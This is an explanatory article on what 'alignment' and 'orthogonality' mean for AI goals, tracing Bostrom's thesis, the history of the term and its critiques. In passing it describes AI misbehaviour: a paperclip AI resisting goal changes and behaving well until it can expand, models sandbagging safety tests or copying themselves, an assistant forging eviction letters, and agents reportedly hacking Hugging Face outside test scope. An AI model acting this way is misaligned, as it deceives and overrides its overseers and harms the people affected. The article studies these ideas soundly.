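# Alignment and Orthogonality as Descriptions of How AI Goals Relate to Human Values

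## Two words from geometry and the different questions they answer

In the study of artificial intelligence (AI), alignment and orthogonality are both terms about an AI system's goals. Alignment is the extent to which those goals match what people told the system to do, what they meant, or what they care about. Orthogonality concerns how the goals relate to the system's intelligence. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defended what he named the "orthogonality thesis", the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go together with more or less any goal.

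Both words come from geometry, where aligned things lie along one line and orthogonal lines meet at a right angle. The orthogonality thesis is not about human values, so it does not compete with alignment as a prediction of how future AI's goals will relate to them, though the two terms can sound like rivals. Many people accept the thesis and spend their careers trying to build an aligned AI.

### Agents, goals and utility

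An agent is anything that chooses actions based on the results it expects. A commuter choosing a route around a traffic jam is an agent, and so, in a limited sense, is a chess program. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only as a means to another goal. A man at the dentist has the instrumental goal of getting a tooth drilled and the final goal, roughly, of living without pain, so he would not want the drilling if he had no toothache.

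A preference ranks one outcome above another. A utility function represents an agent's preferences by giving each outcome a number. For example, a woman might assign 10 to tea, 6 to coffee and 0 to water. The order of the numbers gives her ranking, and the gaps between them determine which gambles she would accept. A coin toss between tea and water has an average utility of 5, so she prefers to take the coffee for certain. The scale is arbitrary. If she doubles every number and adds 3, the utilities become 23, 15 and 3, and the coin toss averages 13, so she still takes the coffee.

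"Values" is the loosest of these terms. Ordinarily, a person's values are what she cares about when she thinks it over, such as keeping a promise that has become inconvenient. Some writers on AI instead use the word for what people *ought* to care about, which may be different. Arbital's *Linguistic conventions in value alignment*, a page on a reference site for alignment theory, distinguishes five possible meanings of "goal": what the programmers said they wanted, what they meant, what they should have wanted, what the AI represents to itself as preferable, and what running the AI tends to bring about. The page reserves "value" for what the programmers should have wanted. It uses "utility" without implying approval, so the word can apply to an agent's preferences even if everyone else finds them worthless.

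### The AI that wants only paperclips

The field's stock example is such an agent. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) imagined a superintelligence whose sole goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. A superintelligence is an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. According to the Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had mentioned the idea earlier on a mailing list. The same entry says the example uses paperclips because nobody is likely to build such a machine and because paperclips stir no feelings.

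*Paperclip maximizer*, an entry on LessWrong, the discussion forum where much of this literature began, defines the AI's utility function as proportional to the number of paperclips multiplied by the seconds each one lasts. Given two actions, the AI takes whichever it expects to yield more. ("Wants" is shorthand for this pattern of choice; the example doesn't require the AI to have feelings.) Everything else matters to it only as a means, so metal, electricity, scientific knowledge and the trust of its owners can all become instrumental goals. In Bostrom's telling, the machine turns the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories, and it resists any attempt to give it a different goal. It resists without any hatred of people, because an AI with a different goal would make fewer paperclips.

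### Alignment: two arrows

Alignment can be pictured using two arrows drawn from one point. One shows the direction in which the AI's choices push the world, and the other shows the direction in which people want it to go. A small angle between them means good alignment. If the second arrow represents human welfare, the paperclip AI is very poorly aligned.

Alignment in this sense does not depend on intelligence. A machine that can barely bend a wire, but whose only goal is paperclips, is exactly as misaligned as the superintelligent one, though far less dangerous.

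The second arrow has to represent the intentions or values of a particular person or group. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines misalignment as an AI's propensity to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms, which may belong to developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. Whether an AI counts as aligned depends on which of these we choose. Suppose a factory owner tells an AI to make as many paperclips as it can, and it melts down the town for raw material. It has followed his literal instruction but not done what he meant. *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, a column in Quanta Magazine, describes a small real case of this kind. A programmer who wanted his robot vacuum cleaner to stop hitting furniture rewarded speed and penalised collisions of the front bumper,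 so the robot started driving backward. If the factory owner did want the town melted down, the AI would be aligned with him but with hardly anyone else.

A paperclip goal might get into a machine in two ways. Bengio and colleagues use "goal misspecification" for cases where the objective developers write down is a poor proxy for the one they intend, and "goal misgeneralisation" for cases where a system learns a goal that fits its training data but carries over wrongly to new situations. Many readers took the paperclip story as a case of misspecification, in which somebody asked for paperclips. The Alignment Forum entry reports that Yudkowsky has since said he meant the second kind, in which people tried to instil a quite different goal and the AI's internal processes settled on one that looks arbitrary from outside.

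It is also unclear what the first arrow represents. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) points out that people who disagree about alignment often disagree about what they want to align, as well as what they want to align it to. Under one concept it describes, an AI is aligned if it "does that which we want it to do". A paperclip AI that behaved perfectly inside a well-run factory while waiting for a chance to expand would pass that test until the day it expanded. It would fail a test of its goals from the start, if anyone could see them, but mostly nobody can. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) quotes a common definition that covers goals, values and behaviour together, but concedes that scientists still largely don't understand what coherent goals or values, if any, today's most advanced systems have. Much current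 research therefore works on behaviour alone, and the first arrow for a present-day system is a guess made from the outside.

### Orthogonality: a graph

On a graph with intelligence along the bottom and goals up the side, each point represents a combination of an intelligence level and a goal. Bostrom's thesis is that, except in a few regions, an agent could exist at any point on this graph. "Intelligence" here means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. It has no moral content, so a burglar who plans well is intelligent in this sense.

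The paperclip AI sits far to the right, at the height marked "paperclips". The much less intelligent wire-bender is to its left, at the same height. Directly above and below the paperclip AI are equally intelligent agents with other goals, such as counting the grains of sand on an island or promoting the welfare of humanity. The thesis implies only that the paperclip AI could exist. Bostrom allows for some exceptions. A system with very little intelligence might be unable to hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

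The right angle in this picture is between the two axes. The graph has no arrow for human values, so it shows no angle between those values and the AI's goals.

The side axis is somewhat misleading, though, because goals have no natural order. Counting sand, for example, is neither higher nor lower than making paperclips. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises this difficulty and notes that such an axis needs a yardstick chosen in advance. One could rank goals by how well they serve human welfare, but then the side axis would measure alignment, and "orthogonal axes" would sound like a finding about how alignment varies with intelligence. Drawing the graph does not establish such a finding. The forum post *Proposal* recommends dropping words of distance, direction and dimension from abstract discussion altogether, because people apply them to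 ideas that have no such properties. That is drastic, but this axis is a fair example of the problem.

### From "any goal is possible" to "the goals will be alien"

The common slip runs like this: intelligence and goals are independent, so the goals of an intelligent AI will be unrelated to human values.

"Independent" can mean that every combination is possible or, as in statistics, that learning one thing gives no information about the other. For example, a car of any horsepower can drive to any town, but powerful cars might still turn up more often in rich towns. Even if horsepower revealed nothing about destination, cars would not be scattered over the map at random, because drivers steer them.

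The same two gaps exist with AI. The possibility of a brilliant paperclip maximizer doesn't imply anything about how common such systems would be among the brilliant AIs that people actually build. And even if an AI's intelligence carried no information about its goals, something else might, such as its builders' intentions. Concluding that AI goals will be unrelated to human values therefore requires a premise about where the goals come from. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* identifies the usual premise, that an AI's goals are like a random draw from the space of all possible goals, and that only a sliver of that space is compatible with human survival. But developers choose what to train for rather than drawing goals at random, and overwhelmingly they would rather not wipe out the world. They may fail, but whether they do is an engineering question on which the graph has no bearing.

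*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes this point about language models, the systems behind chatbots. It grants that a simple agent trained on a game of keys and chests can come to collect keys for their own sake and neglect the chests. But it argues that a system trained on text from nearly all areas of human knowledge is less likely to go wrong in that way, since any current model can explain why ignoring the chests would be a mistake. This is a decent reason to doubt the random draw but a weaker reason to expect good goals, because a paperclip AI could also explain the mistake without caring about it.

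Pointing out this mistake does not show that good goals are likely, either. Bostrom thought that an AI with a simple goal like making paperclips would be easier to create than one with humanlike values. He added in a footnote that a combination of intelligence and goal can be logically possible without being easy to build in practice, even for people who already know how to make the intelligence. These are claims about difficulty, and they need their own support, just as optimistic claims do.

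*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* reports two small polls on how people interpret the orthogonality thesis. In one, 14 of 16 respondents mistakenly took it to imply no relationship, or only an extremely weak one, between intelligence and goals. In the other, which used different wording, 10 of 13 chose options that described mere possibility, though by then an early commenter had called the no-relationship reading clearly false. These polls can't establish how common each reading is, only that people hold both. The confusion comes partly from the word itself. In the two discussions the essay cites from a statistics question-and-answer site, the most upvoted comments use "orthogonal" to mean "not correlated".

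Critics also treat a claim about what is possible as a claim about what is likely. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) dismisses paperclip scenarios as highly unrealistic because they assume "an absolute separation" between intelligence and values, whereas in evolved creatures the two developed together. That may well be a good reason not to expect a paperclip AI. To refute the claim that one is possible, the paper would have to show that no other way of building an intelligence could separate the two.

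### Where the framings compete and where they fit

The definitions of "alignment" and "orthogonality" cannot conflict, but the words suggest different starting points. People align wheels and shelves, which are normally straight and need correcting when they are crooked. Applied to AI, the word suggests a machine whose goals are nearly correct and need adjusting. "Orthogonality" suggests that an AI's goals start with no connection to human ones, so any match is something people had to achieve. These suggestions are not part of the definitions, and they are not evidence about how an AI's goals relate to human values.

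Stuart Armstrong wrote *General purpose intelligence*, a longer defence of the orthogonality thesis, to counter the instinctive reply that a sufficiently smart AI "would figure out the right morality and everything will be fine". He would count the paper a success if it forced people who say this to produce an argument. Yudkowsky's short version is that AIs are not automatically nice. The economist Bryan Caplan, who was debating him at the time, accepted that much in a 2016 reply but found the rest of Yudkowsky's wording too full of jargon to judge. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) makes the more careful claim that training a very capable system does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, including human welfare. Anyone who promises that intelligence will bring goodness with it therefore has to argue for that, and so does anyone who predicts catastrophe.

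Alignment work depends on the thesis in this modest form. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* contrasts it with views on which every AI must end up with the same goals whatever its builders do. Alignment would be unnecessary if every clever AI came to value all sapient life, and impossible if every AI came to pursue only its own survival. Orthogonality rules out both, and Arbital draws the two consequences that matter for policy: people can build a nice AI, and if they botch the attempt, the AI will not decide to be nice anyway. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a paper on growth and existential risk, also connects the thesis to alignment, warning that intelligence by itself should not be expected to ensure it.

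If intelligence does not supply good goals, people have to supply them. In 2003, Bostrom proposed that designers give a superintelligence philanthropic values, and he named two ways they might fail. They might make a mistake and build the paperclip machine, or they might succeed in building an AI that serves only themselves or whoever commissioned it. The second kind of AI would be aligned only with its makers.

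## Where the word "alignment" came from and what it is used to mean

### From "Friendly AI" to "alignment"

Before researchers talked about aligned AI, some of them talked about "Friendly AI". Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, used the phrase for a benevolent AI. *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short introduction, defined it as an AI whose actions are, on the whole, beneficial to humans and humanity. An AI that served only its makers would not qualify. The definition doesn't require warmth, which is most of what people mean when they call someone friendly.

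Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) used another name, "the control problem", for the task of coping with an AI whose preferences might differ from its operator's. The term covered both making the preferences match and shutting the AI inside a secure computer where it can't do damage.

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has described how "alignment" replaced these names. In 2014, MIRI and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell were both looking for a new term, and neither liked "the control problem". Russell suggested "the alignment problem" in conversation, and he and MIRI both began using it publicly. Drafts of MIRI's research agenda still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October but had switched to "aligned AI" by 20 November. Bensinger relied partly on what Yudkowsky told him, and he warns that another colleague, Nate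 Soares, thought the account didn't quite match his own memory.

MIRI wanted a word that implied less than "friendly," which made the whole job sound like putting good values into a machine. MIRI also meant to include monitoring an AI and restricting its abilities. It dropped "value" from Russell's "value alignment" for much the same reason, so that people wouldn't mistake teaching an AI human values for the entire problem. "Value alignment" could also be misread to mean that humans and AIs each have values and reach a compromise between them.

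Russell used his own version in public that November on Edge, a website where scientists debate one another. He wrote that the field should aim for intelligence "provably aligned with human values" instead of pure intelligence. He added, in a passage that the Future of Humanity Institute reproduced, that even fairly unintelligent systems would need a solution to "the value alignment problem". The phrase was unfamiliar enough the next spring that the interviewer in Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015) asked him what it meant. In a later essay for BBVA OpenMind, Russell credited the worry itself to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote in 1960 about the danger of putting the wrong purpose into a machine.

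Russell has since denied coining the name. Shapiro and Shachter had written about "value alignment" in a little-cited 2002 conference paper, but it isn't clear whether he got the phrase from them. He didn't keep it, and the subtitle of his 2019 book uses "the problem of control" instead.

### Intent and outcome

Russell and MIRI agreed on the word "alignment" but meant different things by it. According to Bensinger, Russell was thinking of an AI with good goals that defers to people, while MIRI was thinking of good results, achieved by whatever technical means. People now make the same distinction with the terms "intent alignment" and "outcome alignment". An AI has intent alignment if it is trying to do what its principal (the person or group it works for) wants. Outcome alignment describes the whole project of building and running the AI, and it means that the project leads to good results,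 even if people had to confine the AI to get them.

The standard definition of intent alignment comes from the researcher Paul Christiano, whose *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018) calls an AI A aligned with an operator H if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". Christiano compared A to a human assistant who is trying hard to help. An assistant who goes out to buy apples because they think H likes them, when H prefers oranges, is still aligned because they are trying to do what H wants. Knowing more about H's taste in fruit would make the assistant better at the job but no more aligned. Christiano used the same definition on the podcast AXRP (2021), by then calling it "intent alignment".

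Christiano admitted that the definition was very imprecise. "Trying" is hard to apply to a machine, and knowing what its training rewarded doesn't settle what it is trying to do. Evolution, for example, selected humans for reproductive fitness, but few people try to maximise it. "What H wants" is harder still, and Christiano counted clarifying it as part of the alignment problem.

The two senses can lead to very different judgments of the same situation. Suppose an AI would kill everyone if it escaped, but it is kept in a secure box, where it designs useful medicines. Things are going well by the outcome standard, but the AI is still misaligned by Christiano's standard, and the box is a way of coping with the misalignment.

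Bensinger defends the outcome sense because he thinks researchers should focus on what they ultimately care about. If they perfect a more neatly defined property instead, it could turn out not to matter. Christiano objects that if "alignment" covers everything that produces good outcomes, it no longer distinguishes an AI's alignment from its ability. An AI that predicts the weather better will probably do more good, but few people would call work on forecasting alignment research.

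The early documents don't give either side a clear claim to the word. MIRI's agenda of December 2014 called a system aligned if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals", which sounds closer to Christiano's usage. By July 2016 a second agenda used "aligned" as shorthand for aligned with the operators' interests, which might not be beneficial. Arbital's definition is the broad one, covering how to develop advanced AI so that running it turns out well.

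The difference matters less in daily research than when people set priorities. Christiano thought that practically all of MIRI's work fell under his narrower definition, but he had justified that definition partly by saying that the problems it left out were less urgent. A critic replied that some of them, such as protecting people's values from manipulation by other AIs, seemed urgent, and Christiano conceded that a definition was a bad way to settle the question.

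### How chatbots widened the word

*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) dates the noun phrase "AI alignment" to about 2016, in research on preventing a takeover by advanced AI. For several years "alignment" was mostly a term among people who worried about future superintelligence. Other academics and companies adopted it later.

*Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, an essay by a researcher who had worked on the problem for years, attributes the change to GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 only to predict the next piece of text from the internet, so it didn't follow instructions. It could translate "apple" into French, but the user needed a trick, such as typing a list of English fruits with their French names and leaving the last one blank for the model to fill in. Developers then trained such models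 on human feedback, in which people compare answers and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. This turned the models into a product that anyone could use, and the developers called the training alignment.

OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, one of the first models of this sort, uses the new meaning, which counts even unhelpful answers as misalignment. As Jha and colleagues quote it, the paper describes language models that produce untruthful, toxic or merely unhelpful text as "not aligned with their users". *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* objects that getting a model to do what we want is different from getting it to *want* to do what we want. A model can fail to do what we want simply because it doesn't know how.

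The word has kept spreading. A large AI conference announced a special track on alignment for 2026. Its call for papers, reprinted in Language Log's *Alignment*, covers superintelligence as well as defence against malicious users, public participation and regulation. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) examined 281 papers from the main archive of research on language technology and found that they dealt mostly with technical matters and safety constraints. Comparatively few considered whether a system's values suited a whole population.

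### What the word meant before AI

Rough counts published on the linguistics blog Language Log show that "alignment" was already fashionable when AI researchers chose it. The counts compare it with "results" in research texts on Google, because the total number of texts was also growing. In the early 1970s "results" appeared about ten times as often as "alignment". By 2010–14 "alignment" was ahead, and it has since fallen behind again.

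Many people know the word "alignment" from cars, where a mechanic adjusts the wheels. Potholes and wear gradually undo the adjustment, but the wheels have no motives. Applied to AI, this sense of the word gives no reason to expect a system to resist being adjusted.

Bensinger defended the outcome sense of "alignment" with the example of allied states, which have motives and may both adjust. If he hears that Russia and China are aligned, he assumes that their intentions matter a lot, but so do their circumstances and capabilities. Such an arrangement can be temporary, and it rarely requires either country to value the other's welfare as much as its own, or even to care about the other at all, as long as each expects to gain.

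One critic told Bensinger that "alignment" was an extremely natural word for actually having good intentions. The critic thought it seemed incongruous to call an AI aligned when it might want everyone dead and merely be unable to get away with it. Bensinger replied that many political alliances are like that, and that English already has "nice", "benevolent" and "well-intentioned" to describe good intentions. He also granted that every such analogy is flawed.

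Both usages are ordinary English, so we can't choose between them by consulting a dictionary. But a person who hears that a company's AI is "aligned" probably doesn't picture a hostile prisoner. In a comment on Language Log's post, a reader who works in the technology industry recalled raising a concern with a manager, who answered "I am totally aligned with you", and called it "a warm fuzzy moment". This is only one anecdote, but it shows the neutral word acquiring the warmth that MIRI had tried to avoid by dropping "Friendly".

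Sociologists also used "alignment" as a technical term. Language Log's *Interpersonal and socio-cultural alignment* quotes a 1976 paper, "Aligning actions", in which Randall Stokes and John Hewitt gave the word two meanings. In the first, people adjust their actions to one another's so that they can do something together. In the second, a person whose conduct has departed from what the culture expects tries to close the gap. Aligning actions are mostly talk, such as apologies, disclaimers and explanations of one's motives.

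According to Language Log, the second meaning is exactly what people now mean by AI alignment. The two meanings are close, especially on who adjusts to whom, since the individual adapts to the culture, which stays the same. But an apology can repair a relationship without changing what the person does next. If a chatbot apologised for inventing a fact and then invented another, it would be performing aligning actions in the sociologists' sense, but no AI researcher would call it aligned. There is also no sign that the AI usage comes from the sociologists. Yudkowsky's 2016 talk on the alignment problem doesn't cite them, and Language Log assumes he took "alignment" as an ordinary word.

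In the fantasy game Dungeons & Dragons, alignment is a lasting character trait. The 1974 version had three alignments: lawful, chaotic and neutral. One of the game's creators, Gary Gygax, added a second scale from good to evil in a 1976 article, giving nine combinations. A tyrant can be lawful and evil, for example, while Robin Hood is chaotic and good. A reader of Language Log recalled that the term came from *Chainmail*, an earlier game about large battles, where it meant only which side a creature would fight for. So the word went from describing the side a creature takes to describing its moral nature, which is roughly the difference between how Bensinger and his critic use it.

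The game's two scales also separate respect for rules from concern for others, and calling an AI "aligned" blurs that distinction. For example, an assistant that faithfully serves a wicked owner is much like a lawful evil character.

### Sorting the present uses

Jha and colleagues classify current uses of "alignment" by what is being aligned and which property it must have, and arrive at three ideals.

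In the "task reliability" sense, alignment means that an AI's measurable behaviour on particular tasks matches what its developers intended. Examples include training a chatbot to follow instructions and getting a vision model to describe pictures accurately.

Under "social judiciousness", people judge how AI systems operate in society against some moral standard from outside the company. A system is misaligned if it creates or worsens undesirable social trends, for example by spreading misinformation or expressing opinions unrepresentative of the population.

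In the "takeover avoidance" sense, a very capable future AI is aligned if what it would be optimising for doesn't lead it to seize control or otherwise produce undesirable effects in the world.

Christiano's definition doesn't fit neatly into any of the three. It is about motives, as takeover avoidance is, but the standard is what an operator wants, as in task reliability. Jha and colleagues don't claim their list is complete.

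Their stronger claim is that progress on one ideal can set back another. A recommendation system that maximises clicks may do exactly what its developers intended while making people more addicted or polarised. Reducing a model's false statements helps against misinformation but also makes the model more competent, and therefore more dangerous if it has bad aims. Researchers worried about AI takeover fear, for example, that a model that better understands its own situation could deliberately underperform on safety tests.

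Jha and colleagues accept that the ideals do not always conflict. Removing harmful material from training data, for example, may serve two of them with little harm to the third. How often they conflict is not yet known, and the paper proposes measuring whether fewer false statements go along with a greater capacity for scheming. Even if conflicts are rare, the ideals need different tests. An auditor looking for demographic bias needs different methods from one checking whether an AI can copy itself onto new computers. The EU AI Act mentions "alignment with human intent" without distinguishing among the ideals.

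### One obedient assistant

Suppose a landlord tells his AI assistant to forge letters from the city ordering his tenants to leave. The developer forbids fraud, but the assistant is trying to do what the landlord wants, so it writes convincing letters and the tenants move out.

| Sense of "aligned" | What has to match | Is the assistant aligned? |
|---|---|---|
| Intent alignment with the landlord | The assistant's aims and the landlord's wishes | Yes |
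| Intent alignment with the developer | The assistant's aims and the developer's wishes | No |
| Task reliability | The assistant's outputs and the developer's intentions | No, though it did the landlord's task well |
| Social judiciousness | The effects of the system in use and an outside moral standard | No |
| Takeover avoidance | What the system optimises for and goals that leave people in control | The letters don't settle it |
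| Outcome alignment | The results of running the system and good results | No |

Small changes to the story change the answers. If the assistant refuses because it cares about the developer's rules, it becomes aligned with the developer and is no longer aligned with the landlord. If it tries to obey but misspells the city's name in the forged letters, so that nobody believes them and the tenants keep their homes, it is still intent-aligned with the landlord.

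The landlord and the developer disagree about what the same assistant should do, and a definition based only on "human intentions" leaves open whose intentions count. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, analyses such cases with the principal-agent framework from economics, in which one party delegates work to another whose aims or information may differ. LaCroix concludes that value alignment is a class of problems rather than a single one.

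### Six problems called "the alignment problem"

The division into three ideals grew out of an earlier and longer list. Grietzer (2024), in *The Problem With the Word 'Alignment'*, drew on private writings by Tushita Jha, later one of the authors of the three-way division, and counted six problems that at least some people call "the alignment problem":

1. preventing a takeover by AI agents that come to optimise for something on their own;
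2. making an AI's information processing intelligible to people;
3. getting AI to solve the problems that users or designers set it;
4. making sure that AI strengthens human agency and doesn't erode it;
5. getting advanced AI agents to learn a human utility function;
6. making sure that AI leads to good long-term outcomes for society.

The list is based on the experience of people in the field and doesn't document who uses the word in which way. One reader commented that he had never heard of the problem about human agency under this name. Still, the list helps explain a common disagreement. Many mainstream researchers count any progress on getting AI to solve set problems as alignment work, while people worried about takeover dismiss it as ordinary product development with a safety label. Grietzer thinks the two camps really disagree about whether more reliable AI makes a takeover less likely.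 They could argue about that directly, but because both use the word "alignment", neither has to state its theory.

One popular theory treats learning a human utility function as the key to alignment. Grietzer calls it the Berkeley Model, after a research group in Berkeley, and says it was more dominant in the late 2010s than it is now. On this view, an advanced AI either has a human utility function and is safe, or it wants to take over. Grietzer objects that people treat their friends well without fully knowing what those friends care about, so learning everything about human values can't be necessary. It isn't sufficient either, because an AI could understand those values without caring about them.

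The second objection is stronger. Friends can get by knowing little about each other because they start with so much in common, such as bodies that feel pain, and an AI may not share these things with us. On a separate question, Grietzer also rejects the model's assumption that builders can choose how to aim an AI independently of what to aim it at.

### The "empty signifier"

*The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) argues that "alignment" works as an empty signifier in research on language models. The political theorist Ernesto Laclau used this concept for a term with no fixed meaning that different groups can rally around, each giving it their own meaning. Hardly anyone objects to aligning AI with human values, but researchers variously define the target as human wants, motives, goals, standards, norms of communication, or preferences. The preferences may be those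 people state, those their choices reveal, or those they would have under ideal conditions.

To align a model in practice, developers have to turn the vague term "alignment" into something people can judge, and then collect those judgements. Kirk and colleagues classify the ways of doing this by two choices. Developers can ask about something broad, such as which answer is better, or about a specific trait, such as honesty. They can then define the term they use in detailed guidelines or leave each rater to interpret it.

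A public website asked visitors which of two chatbot answers was better, without saying which qualities to judge or how to define them. Google told its raters what "safety" meant, using objectives derived from its own published principles. Anthropic named helpfulness and harmlessness as traits but mostly let its paid raters decide what the words meant. OpenAI used the broad word "good" when it asked for summaries, but explained at length what makes a summary good. All four kinds of data can go into a model that its makers call aligned. One research team asked its raters how far a text was "aligned with the human value" of morality and left the interpretation to them.

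The criticism applies less within these projects, where the guidelines and raters give "alignment" a definite meaning. The word is closer to meaningless in paper introductions and press releases, which don't mention the raters. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) finds the same gap. In public discussion the term suggests moral harmony between AI and humanity, while in technical work it usually means a narrow proxy, such as a model of which answers raters prefer.

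In practice, people may give a modest result the prestige of the larger idea. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* adds that developers who call a model aligned usually mean that it seems aligned to them. Finding out whether they have succeeded is a separate and possibly harder problem, because nobody can read an AI's goals directly from the finished system.

### Is alignment ill-defined?

The most sweeping criticism is Großmann's *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), whose first claim is that alignment is not well defined. It supports this with a dilemma about how to tell whether an AI is misaligned.

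Results are an unreliable test of alignment, because an aligned system can cause harm by accident and a misaligned one can fail to cause any. Großmann imagines an AI that invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. The AI might have done just what people wanted, but if transformers later did terrible damage, a test based on results would make it misaligned in retrospect. It also isn't clear how many years one should wait before deciding. Courts avoid this problem in negligence cases by asking what a person could have known at the time.

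The other option is to fix a target in advance and compare the AI with that. Someone then has to choose the target, even though people disagree about values, and work out what people want, even though their behaviour is only partial evidence of it. Even a modest target involves moral choices. Researchers trying to remove gender stereotypes from a language system stopped it from associating "receptionist" with women but kept the association for "queen", so they had to decide which associations were harmful.

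The target can also move, because social norms change and AI systems may help to change them, which Großmann calls "performative target shift". An assistant that gradually taught its users to like what it already did would seem more aligned even though its behavior had stayed the same.

Apart from this last point, the argument shows that "alignment" on its own is incomplete, as "north of" is until somebody names a place. That is a smaller fault than being ill-defined. Großmann concedes that developers can specify narrow targets, and the paper contains a good example. In 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and carried on even though they had recognised that the attack was outside the intended scope. The evaluation group METR described this as misalignment. It didn't need a theory of human values to do so, because the limits of the test were already set.

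A more serious difficulty is that human values can change, and specifying them as a target doesn't help much if the AI can change them. One answer that Großmann discusses is to align AI with principles that come out of a fair process, instead of with a fixed list of values. This is more plausible than assuming one correct set of values, but people would then have to agree on what makes a process fair.

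Großmann also claims that alignment can't be guaranteed even when the target is clear, and that it wouldn't be enough anyway. To support the first claim, the paper cites proofs that no general procedure can check every possible AI system for a given alignment property. These are worst-case results, so particular systems may still be easy to check. Scale is a more practical worry, because an AI that misbehaves once in a million uses will do so about ten times a day if people use it ten million times a day.

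For the second, Großmann argues that AI systems that each behave well can behave badly as a group. In one study, teams of AI agents built from models trained on Anthropic's written principles pursued business goals more effectively than single agents, but did worse by ethical criteria. None of the studies the paper cites established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned, so the evidence is suggestive at best. The claim also depends on how alignment is defined. Intent alignment in each AI clearly doesn't guarantee a good society. But if outcome alignment covers everything that follows from building and running AI, a bad result would mean that nobody had achieved it.

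Großmann accepts that alignment research has value but objects to treating it as a complete solution, a much easier position to defend than the one in the paper's title.

### In defence of a broad label

A reader who replied to Grietzer's essay compared "alignment" to "ethics". Someone who studies ethics might design rules for allocating donated organs or ask whether moral statements can be true. The label "ethics" is broad, but it is more informative than "philosophy", and nobody proposes to abolish it. On this view, "alignment" is a useful name for a family of related problems, and people who need more precision can add a qualifier.

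Another reply agreed that the family needs a name and said the trouble is that people talk past one another. It pointed to a workshop at a major machine-learning conference where "alignment" mostly meant getting AI to do its tasks reliably. Someone who attended after reading about AI takeover could misunderstand nearly every talk.

Jha and colleagues recommend routinely adding the extra word. A study of what present-day models seem to prefer could call its subject "preference alignment" and leave readers to judge what the finding implies about a takeover. This would let the field keep its broad name. The adjective "aligned" needs more care, because applying it to a particular AI sounds like reporting a test result. The word "ethical" on a packet of coffee is similarly ambiguous, since it could refer to the farmers' wages, the use of pesticides or the treatment of animals, and shoppers have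 to read the details to find out which.

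## What parallel, orthogonal and opposed goals would imply

If we picture an AI's goals and a person's goals as two arrows, we can measure the angle between them whenever we can write both sets of preferences as numbers. Researchers already do this with the scoring rules they use to train AI systems. This section extends their method by analogy to classify whole agents as parallel, orthogonal or opposed, which the researchers themselves don't do. The worked examples below are new illustrations, not results from their papers.

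### The angle between two agents

Suppose a town has an empty lot and four possible uses for it. A resident assigns utilities of 3 to a park, 1 to a school, −1 to a car park and −3 to a scrapyard. The AI that will make the decision assigns 1, −3, 3 and −1 to the same four uses. Each list is a vector, which here just means a row of numbers in a fixed order. Two numbers would give an arrow on a sheet of paper. Four give an arrow in four dimensions, which nobody can draw, but the rule for finding the angle is the same:

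cosine of the angle = (sum of the products of matching entries) ÷ (length of one vector × length of the other)

A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so both lists have length √20. The products of the matching entries are 3, −3, −3 and 3, which add up to 0, so the cosine is 0. A cosine of 1 would mean that the arrows point the same way, and a cosine of −1 would mean that they point in opposite directions. At 0 they form a right angle, so the resident and the AI have orthogonal goals.

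A right angle means that the resident's agreements and disagreements with the AI cancel out over the whole list. Both rate the park above average and the scrapyard below it, but they disagree about the school and the car park. The AI's choices can still affect her, since it builds the car park, which she dislikes.

Both of these lists average zero. If they didn't, we would have to subtract each list's average before taking the angle. Adding 10 to every number changes none of the preferences, but it turns the lists into (13, 11, 9, 7) and (11, 7, 13, 9), and the cosine of the angle between those is about 0.95. Two orthogonal agents would look almost parallel because of an arbitrary choice of zero point. Subtracting the averages first removes that effect, and the resulting cosine is the Pearson correlation.

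*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave et al., 2020) uses this correlation to compare reward functions, the rules that score an AI's behaviour while it learns by trial and error. The method first puts the functions into a standard form, because two functions can give rewards at different times and still favour the same behaviour. It then converts the correlation into a distance from 0 for perfect agreement to 1 for perfect opposition. Orthogonal functions, which have zero correlation, are about 0.71 apart. Wulfe and colleagues (2022) explain in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* that using the correlation makes the comparison ignore shifts and changes of scale.

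Ordinary distance between the lists would be a poor substitute. In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out that multiplying a reward function by a large number moves it a long way without changing which behaviour it favours. Two functions with tiny rewards of opposite sign are very close together, even though they rank all behaviours in opposite orders.

### Rankings, and the choice of list

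Anyone who distrusts the exact numbers can compare rankings instead. Kendall's tau, a standard measure of rank correlation, is the number of pairs of outcomes that two agents rank in the same order, minus the number they rank in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. The four uses of the lot make six pairs. The resident and the AI agree on three of them, such as preferring the park to the school, and disagree on the other three, so tau is 0.

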